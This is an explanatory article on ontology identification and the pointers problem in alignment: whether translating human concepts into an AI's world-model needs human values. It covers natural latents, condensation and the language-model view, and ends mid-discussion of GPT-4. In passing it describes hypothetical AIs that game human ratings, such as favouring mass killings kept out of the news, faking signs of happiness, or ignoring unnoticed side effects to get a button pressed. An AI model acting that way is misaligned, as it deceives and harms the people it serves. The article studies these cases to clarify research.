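# The pointers problem and ontology identification: does translating human concepts into an AI's world-model require human values?

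## The question and the terms it needs

Ontology identification is the problem of finding whatever in an AI's model of the world corresponds to the concepts people use. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. Suppose a person wants a friend to be happy. Her wish fails if he is miserable but looks cheerful, even if she never finds out. She asks for help from an AI that predicts the friend's behaviour far better than she can, using hormone levels, sleep, spending and thousands of other quantities. None of these is labelled "happy" or corresponds neatly to it, so something has to connect her word to them before the AI can help. Is making that connection a technical job that someone could do without knowing what she or anyone else values? Or do choices along the way, such as whether contentment under sedation counts as happiness, require judgements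 about what matters, so that the translator needs a full account of human values before starting?

A world-model is the internal model that a person or an AI uses to predict and explain what happens. Its ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. A modern physician's ontology includes bacteria and immune cells, while a medieval physician's included humours. A latent variable is a quantity in a world-model that the person or AI infers from observations and never observes directly. Happiness is a latent variable, and so are trees and cars, since eyes register only light and ears only vibration. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video feed. Clinicians infer depression, another latent variable, from a cluster of symptoms because it helps them predict a patient's mood and choose a treatment. An AI that predicted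 the same symptoms in another way might have no such variable.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave the difficulty a mathematical form in 2020. He replaces the person with an idealised agent whose world-model is a causal diagram over a set of variables X, with arrows that run from causes to effects. The agent picks the action *a* that maximises

E[u(X) | do(action = *a*)]

where u is the agent's utility function, which scores states of the world by how much the agent wants them, E is the expectation according to the agent's own world-model, and "do" marks that the agent brings the action about instead of just learning that it happened. This is textbook decision theory. The catch is in what u depends on, which for anything resembling a human is mostly latent variables.

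So the agent can only maximise an estimate, although what it wants concerns the world itself. For example, someone may hope that a man who vanished ten years ago has lived happily since, and never learn whether he has. An AI that pursued the estimate could raise it by controlling what people see. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give lower ranks to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, so the AI learns to favour mass killings that stay out of the news.

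Watching what people do will not repair this. Write *o* for everything the agent will observe, and define a second function

u′(*o*, *a*) = E[u(X) | *o*, do(action = *a*)]

which averages the latent variables away and depends only on observations and actions. If one averages u′ over the observations that each action would bring, the original expectation comes back, so an agent with u′ chooses exactly as an agent with u does. A woman who wants her friend to be happy and a woman who wants to see the signs from which she would infer his happiness behave alike, provided that they reason with the same world-model. The two wishes come apart once an AI that knows more takes over the choosing, because it can find ways to produce the signs alone.

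The AI therefore needs the latent variables themselves. If it plans with the person's world-model, it inherits her mistakes, but if it uses its own, u may have nothing to take as input. The pointers problem is to say what corresponds, in the world or in another world-model, to the latent variables that someone's values are about. To the person, these variables feel like pointers to real things, not parts of a model. Wentworth locates the conceptual difficulty in the pointers, not in the values. The rest of the dispute is about whether the two can be separated that cleanly.

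### The diamond maximiser

Earlier work describes the same difficulty in a single agent whose understanding improves. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent with a goal about the movement of atoms, such as keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent then learns quantum physics, and its new ontology may contain no atoms. An agent is in an ontological crisis when its goal is stated in terms that its improved world-model no longer contains. De Blanc considers stating the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs instead, since their format stays the same whatever the agent learns. He finds this unsatisfactory because the builders of an agent care about what it does to its environment.

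Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, asks for a program that would use unlimited computing power to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Nobody would actually want this, but the goal seems simpler than most things people care about. Those are complex in the sense described by Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* (2016): an AI that had to act rightly without further guidance from humans would need a large amount of information in its utility function. The amount of diamond is just the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. If even this goal fails to carry over into the AI's world-model, the complexity of human values cannot be the cause.

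The programmers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, or they may know that but not how the AI's world-model represents diamonds. The second problem is most severe with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which weighs every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensory inputs. Each hypothesis is a program. Programmers can read its predictions about the webcam feed because they know the feed's format, but they have no general rule for finding a count of diamonds in its inner workings. If they rewarded the agent for pictures of diamonds instead, it would produce pictures rather than diamonds.

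Suppose programmers who know about atoms but nothing deeper require every hypothesis to use one format they can read. Their agent, AIXI-atomic, can consider only simulated universes of classical atoms, in which carbon has the type number 6. Its utility function counts the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms, so diamonds are easy to find in any hypothesis. But the agent runs in the real universe, where atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, and it will eventually get experimental results that no simple arrangement of classical atoms can explain. We would like it to conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and carry on as before, but its hypotheses can contain only classical atoms. The simplest one that still fits the data is probably a gigantic computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's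 webcam. AIXI-atomic would then try to make diamond in the universe outside that imaginary computer, and it is far from clear what it would do in ours.

Adding other kinds of hypothesis would not help by itself. If nothing in a quantum universe counts as a type-6 atom under the utility function, the function returns zero there, and the agent acts just as it would if it gave such universes no probability. The agent also needs a step that Arbital calls utility rebinding, which attaches the terms of the old utility function to their counterparts in the new ontology. The Arbital entry offered no candidate formula for this step.

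An actual AI would run into this problem well before it discovered any physics. According to a tutorial on LessWrong, it might find a more efficient way to represent what it already knows, and programmers who had located "carbon" in the old representation would lose track of it. The AI could ask its programmers what they meant, but it would first have to find them in its new world-model. If the old model described them as collections of classical atoms, the AI could no longer identify them or the diamonds.

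Rebinding also raises the question of whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond, which physics can't answer. All carbon atoms have six protons, but carbon-14 has two more neutrons than the common carbon-12. It is heavier but forms the same chemical bonds. The original goal doesn't cover this case, since whoever wrote it had never heard of neutrons. The question seems minor for diamonds, but Arbital compares it to whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of how much people should care about it. That question becomes pressing once people learn that minds have parts and that some animals have some of them. Rebinding "person" to a description of brain regions and abilities would decide whether chimpanzees count, perhaps without anyone noticing. The entry concludes that rebinding can decide questions of value, but it also suggests that a formal part of the problem might be separable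 from the rest, such as how to rebind "carbon" if carbon-12 were the only isotope. So the diamond example, which was meant to keep values out, still involves them in borderline cases, and much depends on how many such cases there are.

### Degrees of dependence on values

Value specification means giving an AI a full and correct account of what people value, or a procedure that yields one. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein doubt that anyone could write such an account by hand even for simple tasks, because an intention like curing cancer without doing anything bad depends on a lot of shared context. They look instead to AIs that learn values from labelled examples, which raises the problem of ontology identification. Labels attached to states of the AI's world-model stop working when its ontology changes, while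 labels attached to observations require the AI to work out which objects in its world-model they concern. The examples may also mislead the AI. If it is given many observations of happy people labelled "good", the simplest generalisation may be that people value human-shaped things that imitate happiness, and an AI that drew this conclusion might start building animatronic dolls.

Soares and Fallenstein distinguish this problem from that of motivating an AI to do what its builders meant. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet they use contraceptives. An AI could likewise understand perfectly what its builders meant but have no motive to act on it, and a good translation of their concepts would not give it one.

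Specifying values requires some translation between ontologies, and Alignment Forum's *Value identification* lists ontology identification among the difficulties of specifying valuable outcomes to an AI. The open question is whether translation also depends on human values, which it could do to different degrees.

A task is value-neutral if someone can do it correctly without any information about what people value. For example, working out how a drug changes a hormone level is value-neutral. A task is value-laden if it requires some information about what people value. Alignment Forum's *Value-laden* gives the example of an AI that is to cure cancer without important side effects. The cure might raise a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5 per cent, which probably matters little, or raise serotonin by 5 per cent, which matters a good deal if it alters the patient's emotional state.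 An AI could predict both changes perfectly and still be unable to tell which is important. Similarly, some people would call vodka a poison and others would not, even if they agreed about everything it does to the body. The entry reserves "value-laden" for categories that require a lot of complicated information about human goals. The weaker definition above is more useful for the question about translation because it includes concepts that require only a little.

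A task is values-complete if it depends so heavily on human values that solving it in general would amount to solving value specification. The term is modelled on "NP-complete" in computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be quickly converted into it, so that a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for all of them. According to LessWrong's *AI-complete*, the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" by analogy, for problems whose solution would be equivalent to creating artificial general intelligence. Some people have tried to formalise the term, but it is mostly used to convey that something is very hard. Machine translation is a standard example, yet it became good enough for everyday use years before anyone could plausibly claim that a machine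 had general intelligence, so informal claims of completeness call for some care.

The nearest forerunner of "values-complete" is "FAI-complete". LessWrong's *FAI-complete*, which dates from 2013 or earlier, applies the term to any problem whose solution would be equivalent to creating Friendly AI, an older name for AI that is reliably good for people. The entry extends the label to designs that look safe because they are limited, such as an oracle that only answers questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that someone could ask the oracle "What should I do?", and that if it could answer correctly, it would already embody a solution to the whole Friendly AI problem.

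"Values-complete" has no settled formal definition, and nobody has specified what would count as reducing value specification to translation. In a variant of the oracle argument, suppose a translator could find the counterpart of any human concept in any world-model. Asking it for the counterpart of "a good outcome" would complete value specification. Translation would then be values-complete, but only trivially, because evaluative concepts are among those it covers. The claim is only interesting for concepts that look factual, such as "diamond", "alive" or "happy". The question is whether a translator that handled all of those correctly, in every situation, would have to contain a full account of human values. The qualifier "in general" also matters, because NP-complete problems have many easy instances, and translation might likewise be values-complete in general while most of the cases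 anyone needs are easy.

### What hangs on the answer

If translation is value-neutral, researchers can work on it separately from the question of what people value. They can study it using goals that nobody cares about, such as goals about diamond, and check their results against known facts. People who disagree about morals or politics can inspect the same translation and agree that it is correct. An AI would predict what each plan leads to, the translation would put the predictions into human terms, and people would judge the outcomes. Mistakes in the translation would be factual mistakes that outsiders could catch.

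If the translation problem is values-complete, a team cannot build the translator now and deal with values later, because it would need an account of human values to tell a right translation from a wrong one. The diamond maximiser would be a poor place to start, since it leaves out human values, the part that makes the problem hard. Someone would also have to decide whose values to use, because a vodka drinker and a teetotaller may want different translations of "poison".

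Translation could also be value-laden but far from values-complete. The division of labour would then still hold in a weaker form. People would answer questions about unclear cases as they came up, and the practical issue would be how many questions they had to answer.

People who have worked on the problem disagree about whether translation requires values. Some hold that one can match concepts without reference to values, because the structure of the world leads very different learners to many of the same latent variables. Others argue that language models have already learned human concepts from human writing, so nobody has to build the translation from scratch. Another proposal is to separate factual questions from value judgements by having the AI report truthfully what would happen and letting people judge whether they want it. Opponents reply that extending a concept to cases unlike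 those in which people formed it requires values, as with carbon-14 and the chimpanzee. When something a person values, such as ghosts, turns out to have no counterpart in the better model, some conclude that the translation has to follow the person's own standards for revising beliefs and goals. It is also possible that people's ordinary factual concepts already depend on values. Finally, one can accept that translation is value-laden but deny that it is values-complete, arguing that it needs only a modest part of what people value.

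## The view that concepts can be matched without reference to values

Trees illustrate the case for value-neutral translation, since they grow in many places on Earth and a person who examines one learns something about the others. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that even an alien or an AI with a radically different world-model could recognise this pattern because it is useful for prediction, whether or not the observer likes trees or wants timber. If most of what people care about is like trees in this respect, a translator can look for whatever plays the same predictive role in the AI's world-model without being told why the concept matters.

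According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, this is the normal situation, because the world has enough structure that many different kinds of mind, learning about it separately, end up with roughly the same high-level concepts. These would include most everyday human concepts. The hypothesis would fail if different minds did not converge, or if they converged on concepts that leave out some of ours.

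Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start with informal evidence for convergence. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. Researchers find structure in neural networks that people can interpret, and different networks seem to develop similar internal representations. This evidence doesn't guarantee a match because, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out, two models can make exactly the same predictions and have completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which translation is possible anyway.

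### Natural latents

Suppose two agents, Alice (the human) and Bob (the AI), each have a probabilistic model of two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, which might be two places or two periods of time. They assign the same probabilities to everything that could happen in X₁ and X₂, but each uses their own latent variables to explain how the parts are connected. Alice wants to know when her latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latents he uses. Her latent's value could then be worked out from his.

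The answer depends on two conditions. A latent Λ satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]

Someone who already knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁. A latent satisfies redundancy if either part alone is enough to work it out, so that for some functions f₁ and f₂

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent satisfies both conditions, redundancy and mediation. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. It is redundant because a thermometer in any small region gives the same reading. It is a mediator because, once someone knows the temperature, they learn nothing more about the molecules in one region from the positions and speeds of those in a distant region. Either condition is easy to meet alone. A constant is redundant because anyone can know its value without looking at either part, and a complete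 copy of one part is a mediator because it contains all that the part could reveal about the other. A latent that meets both conditions contains exactly the information the two parts share.

Few real cases meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also define approximate versions. They measure the shortfall in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Write H(Λ | X₁) for the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after someone has seen X₁. Approximate redundancy requires

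H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

for some small ε. Approximate mediation puts a limit on the distance between the true distribution and one in which the parts really are independent given Λ:

D_KL( P[Λ, X₁, X₂] ‖ P[Λ] P[X₁ | Λ] P[X₂ | Λ] ) ≤ ε

Here D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In this case it equals the number of bits that X₁ gives about X₂ to someone who already knows Λ.

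### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem is that a mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and some other latent Λ′ is redundant over them. Since each part alone fixes Λ′, both parts contain the information about Λ′. But all the information that the parts share passes through Λ, so Λ must fix Λ′ as well. If the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

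H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Someone who knows Λ may still be unsure about Λ′, and the terms come from bounding that uncertainty. Observing X₁ would remove it, apart from one redundancy error, so X₁ holds information about Λ′ that Λ lacks. X₂ also determines Λ′, apart from a second redundancy error, so X₁ would give information about X₂ that Λ lacks. Mediation limits that information to at most ε_med.

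For translation, let Λ′ be Alice's latent and Λ be Bob's. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so it is a function of any mediator Bob might use. Wentworth and Lorell also show that, among latents that mediate, only natural ones have this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since both are mediators. Alice's latent is a function of his in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it alone, which is the redundancy condition.

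This argument does not depend on what Alice or Bob wants. The function from Bob's latents to Alice's is the same even if Alice loves trees and Bob is indifferent to them. If human concepts are natural latents, finding their counterparts in an AI's world-model is a problem in probability theory. This is the strongest argument that value-neutral translation is possible in principle.

The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way and agree exactly on the probabilities for both parts together. They may disagree about everything else, and Bob can use data that Alice has never heard of. Bob's latents must also explain the whole connection between the two parts, which seems a mild requirement, since anyone modeling both parts would aim for it.

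The theorem also guarantees only that Bob's latent contains the information in Alice's, and puts no limit on how hard that information is to extract. If Bob's latent is a copy of X₁, it determines Alice's latent only in the way a video recording determines whether there is a tree in the picture. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words go with which latents, but they have some reason to hope for more. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so a system with limited capacity to pass information along should tend to represent it explicitly. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that has to cope with losing any one input should tend to track it. Both expectations are plausible, but they are intuitions about how systems develop, which the theorems do not cover.

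### A coin flipped 1,000 times

Suppose Alice flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips, X₂ the last 500 and Λ the bias. The flips are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds approximately, because the share of heads in 500 flips typically falls within about two percentage points of the bias (for a fair coin, the standard error is √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points). Wentworth and Lorell treat 1,000 rolls of a die the same way. They split the rolls into two halves because their error bound gets worse as the number of separate observations grows.

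Bob is a large neural network trained on the same kind of data, and nothing in it is labelled "bias". Wentworth's *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) describes two tests a researcher could apply to the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally). If some activations make the two halves independent, they must encode the bias, perhaps along with other things. If she can estimate the activations from either half alone, the bias must contain all the information in them. Activations that pass both tests match the bias, up to a relabelling and some error. She can therefore check a proposed translation without asking why anyone would care about the coin.

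No finite number of flips can determine the exact bias, though, because it is a number with endless decimal places. Rounding does not fully solve this. If Alice rounds coarsely, the halves are still dependent given the rounded value, and if she rounds finely, the two halves will often give different rounded values. Wentworth and Lorell therefore use a yes-or-no variable that is easy to recover in their numerical example, namely whether heads outnumber tails. This variable isn't a mediator, because a 55 per cent coin and a 95 per cent coin both favour heads. But someone else's mediator still determines it, because that only requires the variable to be redundant.

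The example uses two batches of 1,000 coin flips and assumes that every bias was equally likely at the start. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, compared with one bit before seeing any flips. The theorem then gives a bound of about 0.12 bits on the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the bias. With batches of 500, the uncertainty is about 0.08 bits and the bound is about 0.16.

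Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, heads will almost certainly outnumber tails in both halves, but if it is exactly fair, the result in one half doesn't help predict the result in the other. So a small average error may mean the translation is nearly perfect for most coins and worthless for a few.

Now suppose that Alice cares only about whether flip number 17 came up heads. The first half of the flips includes the answer, but someone who has seen only the second half can only estimate the bias and guess, which leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty on average. The redundancy condition therefore fails, and the theorem doesn't apply. Bob can keep the bias, forget flip 17 and still predict the second half just as well, and then nobody could recover flip 17 from his latent.

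### Whether the things people care about qualify

The happiness of the man who vanished ten years ago seems more like flip 17 than like the bias, because it leaves no trace in anything that the person hoping for it will see. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents* says the remaining challenge is that people often care about things that ordinary sensors come nowhere near settling. This may be less difficult than it looks, because X₁ and X₂ don't have to be observed by the person hoping for his happiness. Someone who lived with the man could learn a good deal about his happiness from either his sleep or his conversation alone. An AI could learn the concept from people whose lives leave such traces and then apply it to him. This would work if his happiness is the same kind of thing as theirs, which is a fair assumption for a human being.

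It is less clear that "happiness" meets the two conditions at all. In 2024 Wentworth expected that concepts like cars, trees and orange-ness could be grounded in natural latents, but only through more complicated structures that combine several of them, which were still unfinished. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) warns that nearly every example in it has subtleties that might stop the latent from being natural. The coin shows how this can happen even in a very simple case. The original work on natural latents used a looser redundancy condition, under which a part only had to support a probability estimate of the latent. Wentworth and Lorell later believed they had proved that whenever a looser latent exists, a strict one does too. They have since reported a fatal flaw in the proof, and the question is open.

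*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), by someone working through the theory in detail, criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly using gases, dogs and biased coins as examples while very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness, which it says are the concepts that matter for alignment. The post proposes test cases ranging from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. One commenter pointed out that dogs tend to sort objects by size and texture, while people rely more on shape, and suggested that useful concepts may depend on an agent's goals. Someone replied that goals and senses will certainly shape an agent's concepts, but that some concepts may be so useful that nearly all agents acquire them, an empirical claim that people will eventually learn how to test. Another commenter doubted that even "chair" would pass such a test, because stools, rocking chairs and airplane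 seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them, which is a fact about what people want to do.

The chair is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because an AI that predicts what people do has a reason to track which objects they can sit on. Many other concepts that depend on human purposes could also help it make predictions, as long as its data include people. To draw the boundary of "chair", the AI would still need information about what people want, so the translation would depend on values in a modest sense. But the AI would track this information as facts about human behaviour, and nobody would have to supply it separately.

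A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* also objects that it is circular to begin with the conviction that dogs are things and then look for mathematics that makes them so. Thermodynamics, by contrast, began with a puzzle about heat and only later arrived at entropy. If researchers choose the variables X₁ and X₂ so that a familiar human concept comes out as natural, their success is little evidence that an AI would have found the concept without them. The commenter admits that nobody can study the world without some concepts of their own. In a fairer test, researchers would fix the variables first and then check which concepts come out as natural.

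### When the AI predicts better

The assumption that Alice and Bob agree exactly causes the most trouble for AI. People want help from an AI largely because it predicts better than they do, so in the cases that matter most, they and the AI will often assign different probabilities. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, one commenter hoped for a version of the theorem that tolerates small disagreements. Such a theorem would guarantee a translation for any part of the world that a superintelligent AI did not predict much better than people do. The authors replied that their theorems do not always hold when agreement is only approximate, although one version does. That version is based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers all computer programs and could not be carried out on a real computer.

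A second commenter suggested having the AI gather information for people. People and the AI would start from the same predictions, the AI would observe things people can't, and people would read the variable they care about from its latents. The authors expected the lack of robustness to cause problems there too. So the guarantee is strongest where the AI knows about as much as people do, and it may fail where the AI knows more, which is where translation is needed. This does not show that translation would need values, since the missing piece could be purely mathematical.

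### Differences that hardly affect prediction

The error bound relates more directly to values. It is an average over cases weighted by probability, so a rare case contributes very little, however much people care about it.

Suppose one surgical patient in 10,000 is paralysed by the drugs but awake and in pain, while the others are unconscious. A translation of "unconscious" that applied to all 10,000 patients would give no information about which patient is awake. The average loss would be at most about 0.0015 bits, less than a fiftieth of the error in the coin example. Anyone who accepted the coin translation as accurate would have to accept this one by the same standard, but most people would find it horrifying.

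A defender of value-neutral translation can reasonably reply that being awake leaves traces in brain activity and in what patients remember later. If researchers include both among the variables that Alice and Bob have to predict, wakefulness may well be a natural latent of its own, and its counterpart is then a factual matter. But to include them, someone has to know which differences are worth checking. That is some information about values, though far less than a full account of them. Researchers could instead demand an error so small that no rare distinction gets lost. This needs no information about values, but it might rule out almost every useful approximation.

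*The Pointers Problem* mentions a less dramatic case, a smile that is really a rictus grin. If such faces are rare, an AI can mistake every one of them for happiness and still predict people's behaviour very well on average. Its average accuracy also stops being a good guide once it starts to act, because its plans can make a rare situation common.

### Translations that return an error

Wentworth allows that some concepts may have no counterpart. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objected that people should not impose a general matching procedure from outside. Wentworth replied that such a procedure probably exists if it can return an error when it finds no match, instead of supplying a wrong one. He expected relatively few errors in practice but conceded that there is no obviously correct way to handle them.

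Natural latents suggest how this could work. The translator would search the AI's world-model for something that matches Alice's concept, measure how far that candidate falls short of mediation and redundancy, and report an error if the shortfall was above some limit. It should report an error for "the happiness of ghosts", because nothing in the world-model would match well enough. Values would then matter only in the cases that produced errors, and people could decide those one at a time.

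Making sure that the translator refuses whenever it should is harder. A friend's cheerful appearance shows in both his face and his voice, so "looks cheerful" could be redundant over the two. A translator asked for "happy" might return "looks cheerful" with a very small measured error. The test would show that this latent is natural, but not that it is the one Alice meant. She could tell the two apart by adding observations on which they differ, such as what the friend says in private when he has no reason to pretend. But she would have to know in advance how appearance and happiness differ, or the AI would have to tell her. Someone also has to set the error limit, and as the example of the surgical patients shows, no single number of bits is right for every concept. Failing openly is a sensible aim and works well for concepts that have no counterpart, but when a concept has several plausible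 counterparts, the translator may have no reason to report an error.

### Condensation and the choice of questions

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation is the main rival to natural latents. According to *Elementary Condensation* (2026), the theory's central claim is roughly that there is a right answer about which concepts are in some data, and that any two agents who divide the data up well enough will agree on it.

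Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains the theory with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerk keeps notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and has to fetch every notebook tagged with any question asked. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If the notebook on each subject had its own chapter on differential equations, the clerk would fetch that material twice for a visitor who asked about both. A separate notebook on differential equations, tagged with the questions on both subjects, avoids the repetition. In the mathematical version, the questions become "given variables" and the notebooks become latent variables. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the notebooks fetched contain exactly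 as much information as the answers. Eisenstat proved that if two agents have nearly perfect condensations of the same given variables, their latents approximately correspond.

*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of the agreement between two condensations. Condensation also covers layered concepts, but its guarantee is weaker because one agent's latent may be a function of the other's only in combination with the more general latents above it.

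The summary also gives an example of 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters in two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones does perfectly when asked about all 36 points together, but badly on most smaller selections. A model with latents for the clusters and groups does much better on those, though still not perfectly, because one point gives only a rough idea of its cluster's centre. The example helps show why different learners might settle on the same clusters. But perfect condensation is not always possible, even approximately, and Demski notes that the theory leaves out the amount of computation required, which matters a great deal to any real mind.

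Condensation's contribution to the question about values is its account of the starting point. Demski reads the given variables as "questions of interest to us", and in *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) he observes that both theories start by assuming the agents share a few variables. Everything else counts as relevant or irrelevant relative to those. People's interests could therefore affect which variables are chosen, before the mathematics starts.

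Carbon-14 shows how much the choice of variables might matter. If the starting variables are ordinary chemical reactions, carbon-12 and carbon-14 behave almost identically, and the theory gives Alice and Bob a single concept of carbon. If the variables also include mass and radioactivity, both of which reveal the isotope, the difference becomes a separate latent. Each answer is correct for its own variables, and neither theory contains a rule for choosing between them. Still, choosing the variables requires much less than an account of human values. A jeweller and an archaeologist can ask different questions about carbon, and each can check the other's translation. Their interests determine what gets translated, but once they have specified that precisely enough, the rest is a factual matter. It remains an open question whether they can do so for cases they have never thought of.

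### The state of the evidence

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. The numerical examples behind the theorems use coins and artificial clusters, where the researchers know the right latent because they built it into the data. These examples confirm that the mathematics works in simple cases, but they can't show how many human concepts are natural latents.

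Wentworth and Lorell cite trained neural networks as evidence that concepts converge. But when a reader asked how the theory might contribute to AI safety, one of them replied that anyone trying to apply it directly to large language models is probably "very deeply confused". He wanted to finish the underlying theory of agents first. Until someone measures mediation and redundancy for a concept like happiness in a real network, the networks support the natural abstraction hypothesis only informally, through the human-like concepts that researchers seem to find in them.

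## The view that language models already hold human concepts

Language models learn to predict human writing, much of which is about happiness, danger, friendship and other things people care about. A network that predicts this text well presumably has to keep track of what the writers meant. On this view, the AI has already learned the concept "happy" from the people who use it, so nobody needs to search an alien ontology for its counterpart. One reader of Wentworth's 2020 post gave the example of a robot run by a language model that is asked to pass the butter. The robot identifies the yellow block on the dish and hands it over, rather than looking for other butter farther away. It can do this without a formula for what "butter" refers to, which people can't produce either.

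The view is weaker than the natural abstraction hypothesis, since it requires only that a mind trained on human writing learns human concepts, not that all capable minds arrive at the same ones. It could also be true even if translation is not value-neutral. Human writing records what people want as well as what they believe, so if drawing the boundary of "poison" takes some information about values, a language model may have learned it from the same writing.

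### Finding a variable and making an AI care about it

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made an early version of this argument in the comments under *The Pointers Problem*. He thought a highly capable AI would probably understand very well what he meant by an English word, and even what a wiser version of him, with more coherent concepts, would want the word to refer to. If so, he could find the right variable in the AI's world-model just by expressing his concept in English. Making the AI care about that variable would be a separate task, which he called the motivation problem. For example, someone might explain human happiness to an alien until they agree on exactly what the word covers, and the alien might still not care whether anyone is happy. Ngo argued that if this is a pointers problem at all, it is very different from the one posed by a child who believes in ghosts.

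Wentworth replied with a thought experiment. Suppose an AI's only goal is to get a person to press a button as often as possible, and she promises to press it if the AI designs her a fusion power generator. Even if the AI knows exactly what she has in mind, it has no reason to avoid harmful side effects that she is unlikely to notice before she presses the button. To train the AI differently, she would need a feedback signal that depends on what she means, not on what she notices. So even if some of the AI's internal variables represent her meaning, she has to know which ones they are or have some other way to single them out.

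Ngo worried that this used the word "pointer" so broadly that it covered a whole plan for alignment. He imagined four aliens. One obeys any command it understands, so a precise English phrase is enough. Another learns from rewards and needs a few labelled examples. A third would acquire human values only through brain surgery, so the surgeon has to know which neurons to operate on. A fourth would acquire them only after thousands of years of artificial selection. Wentworth saw the same problem in all four cases. The phrase, the examples or the choice of neurons has to pick out what people want and nothing else. He agreed that getting the alien to follow a correct specification was a separate problem.

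So an AI may have a variable for happiness that people can't single out, and even if they can, the AI may not act on it. Ontology identification is about singling the variable out. The button story is mostly about what the AI acts on, as Ngo said, but it also shows why a sentence the AI understands perfectly may be useless to the person designing its training.

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, questioned whether the AI would understand the sentence. An AI might have a very deep model of fusion generators that keeps only what makes fusion efficient and leaves out most details of how people build them. His own idea of a generator is more concrete and includes safety guidelines. He and the AI would then use the same word for different things, much as successive theories in physics have used "gravity" for different things. The example is a problem for the view that translation is value-neutral,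 because the missing part of the concept is there to protect people. It is less of a problem for the view that language models learn human concepts, because the text a network learns from would include the safety guidelines too if it was trained on what engineers write about reactors.

A later commenter pointed out that "the AI will understand what I mean" has two possible meanings. One is that the AI knows which items in its own world-model correspond to those in the speaker's, so that both refer to the same things in the world. The other is that the AI predicts very well what the speaker does in response to words, such as pressing a button or agreeing that the two now understand each other. The commenter asked whether getting better at predicting reactions eventually produces shared reference.

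An AI's ability to predict people's reactions may help considerably in identifying their concepts. Suppose a woman's friend looks cheerful but cries every night. An AI that predicted only her first reaction to him would track how cheerful he looks. A more capable AI would also predict that, on learning about the crying, she would say he was never happy. Questions about her fully informed reactions would therefore get much closer to happiness itself. They would not help where no evidence she could follow distinguishes a sign of a concept from the concept itself, or where she has no settled reaction to predict, for example on whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as a diamond.

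### The dispute over GPT-4

Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had often illustrated the danger of AI with wishes that go wrong. In one story, someone wishes for his mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. In another, from a Disney film, Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. When GPT-4 followed ordinary instructions sensibly, some people concluded that MIRI had been wrong. MIRI usually answered that it had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making the AI care about them.

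Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought this answer skipped a step. The missing step was a function that people can consult, which takes a description of an outcome and returns a judgement of how good it is. He placed it between an AI understanding human values and an AI caring about them. An AI that understands human values doesn't necessarily provide such a function, since it might lie or stay silent. Barnett argued that MIRI had expected the function to be hard to obtain, and he quoted Soares's 2016 remark that extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". GPT-4 already answered ethical questions openly and about as sensibly as an average person. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good or bad and use the reply as an adequate "human value function". By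 adequate he meant roughly as good as human judgement, which he thought was the standard that the burning-building story implied.

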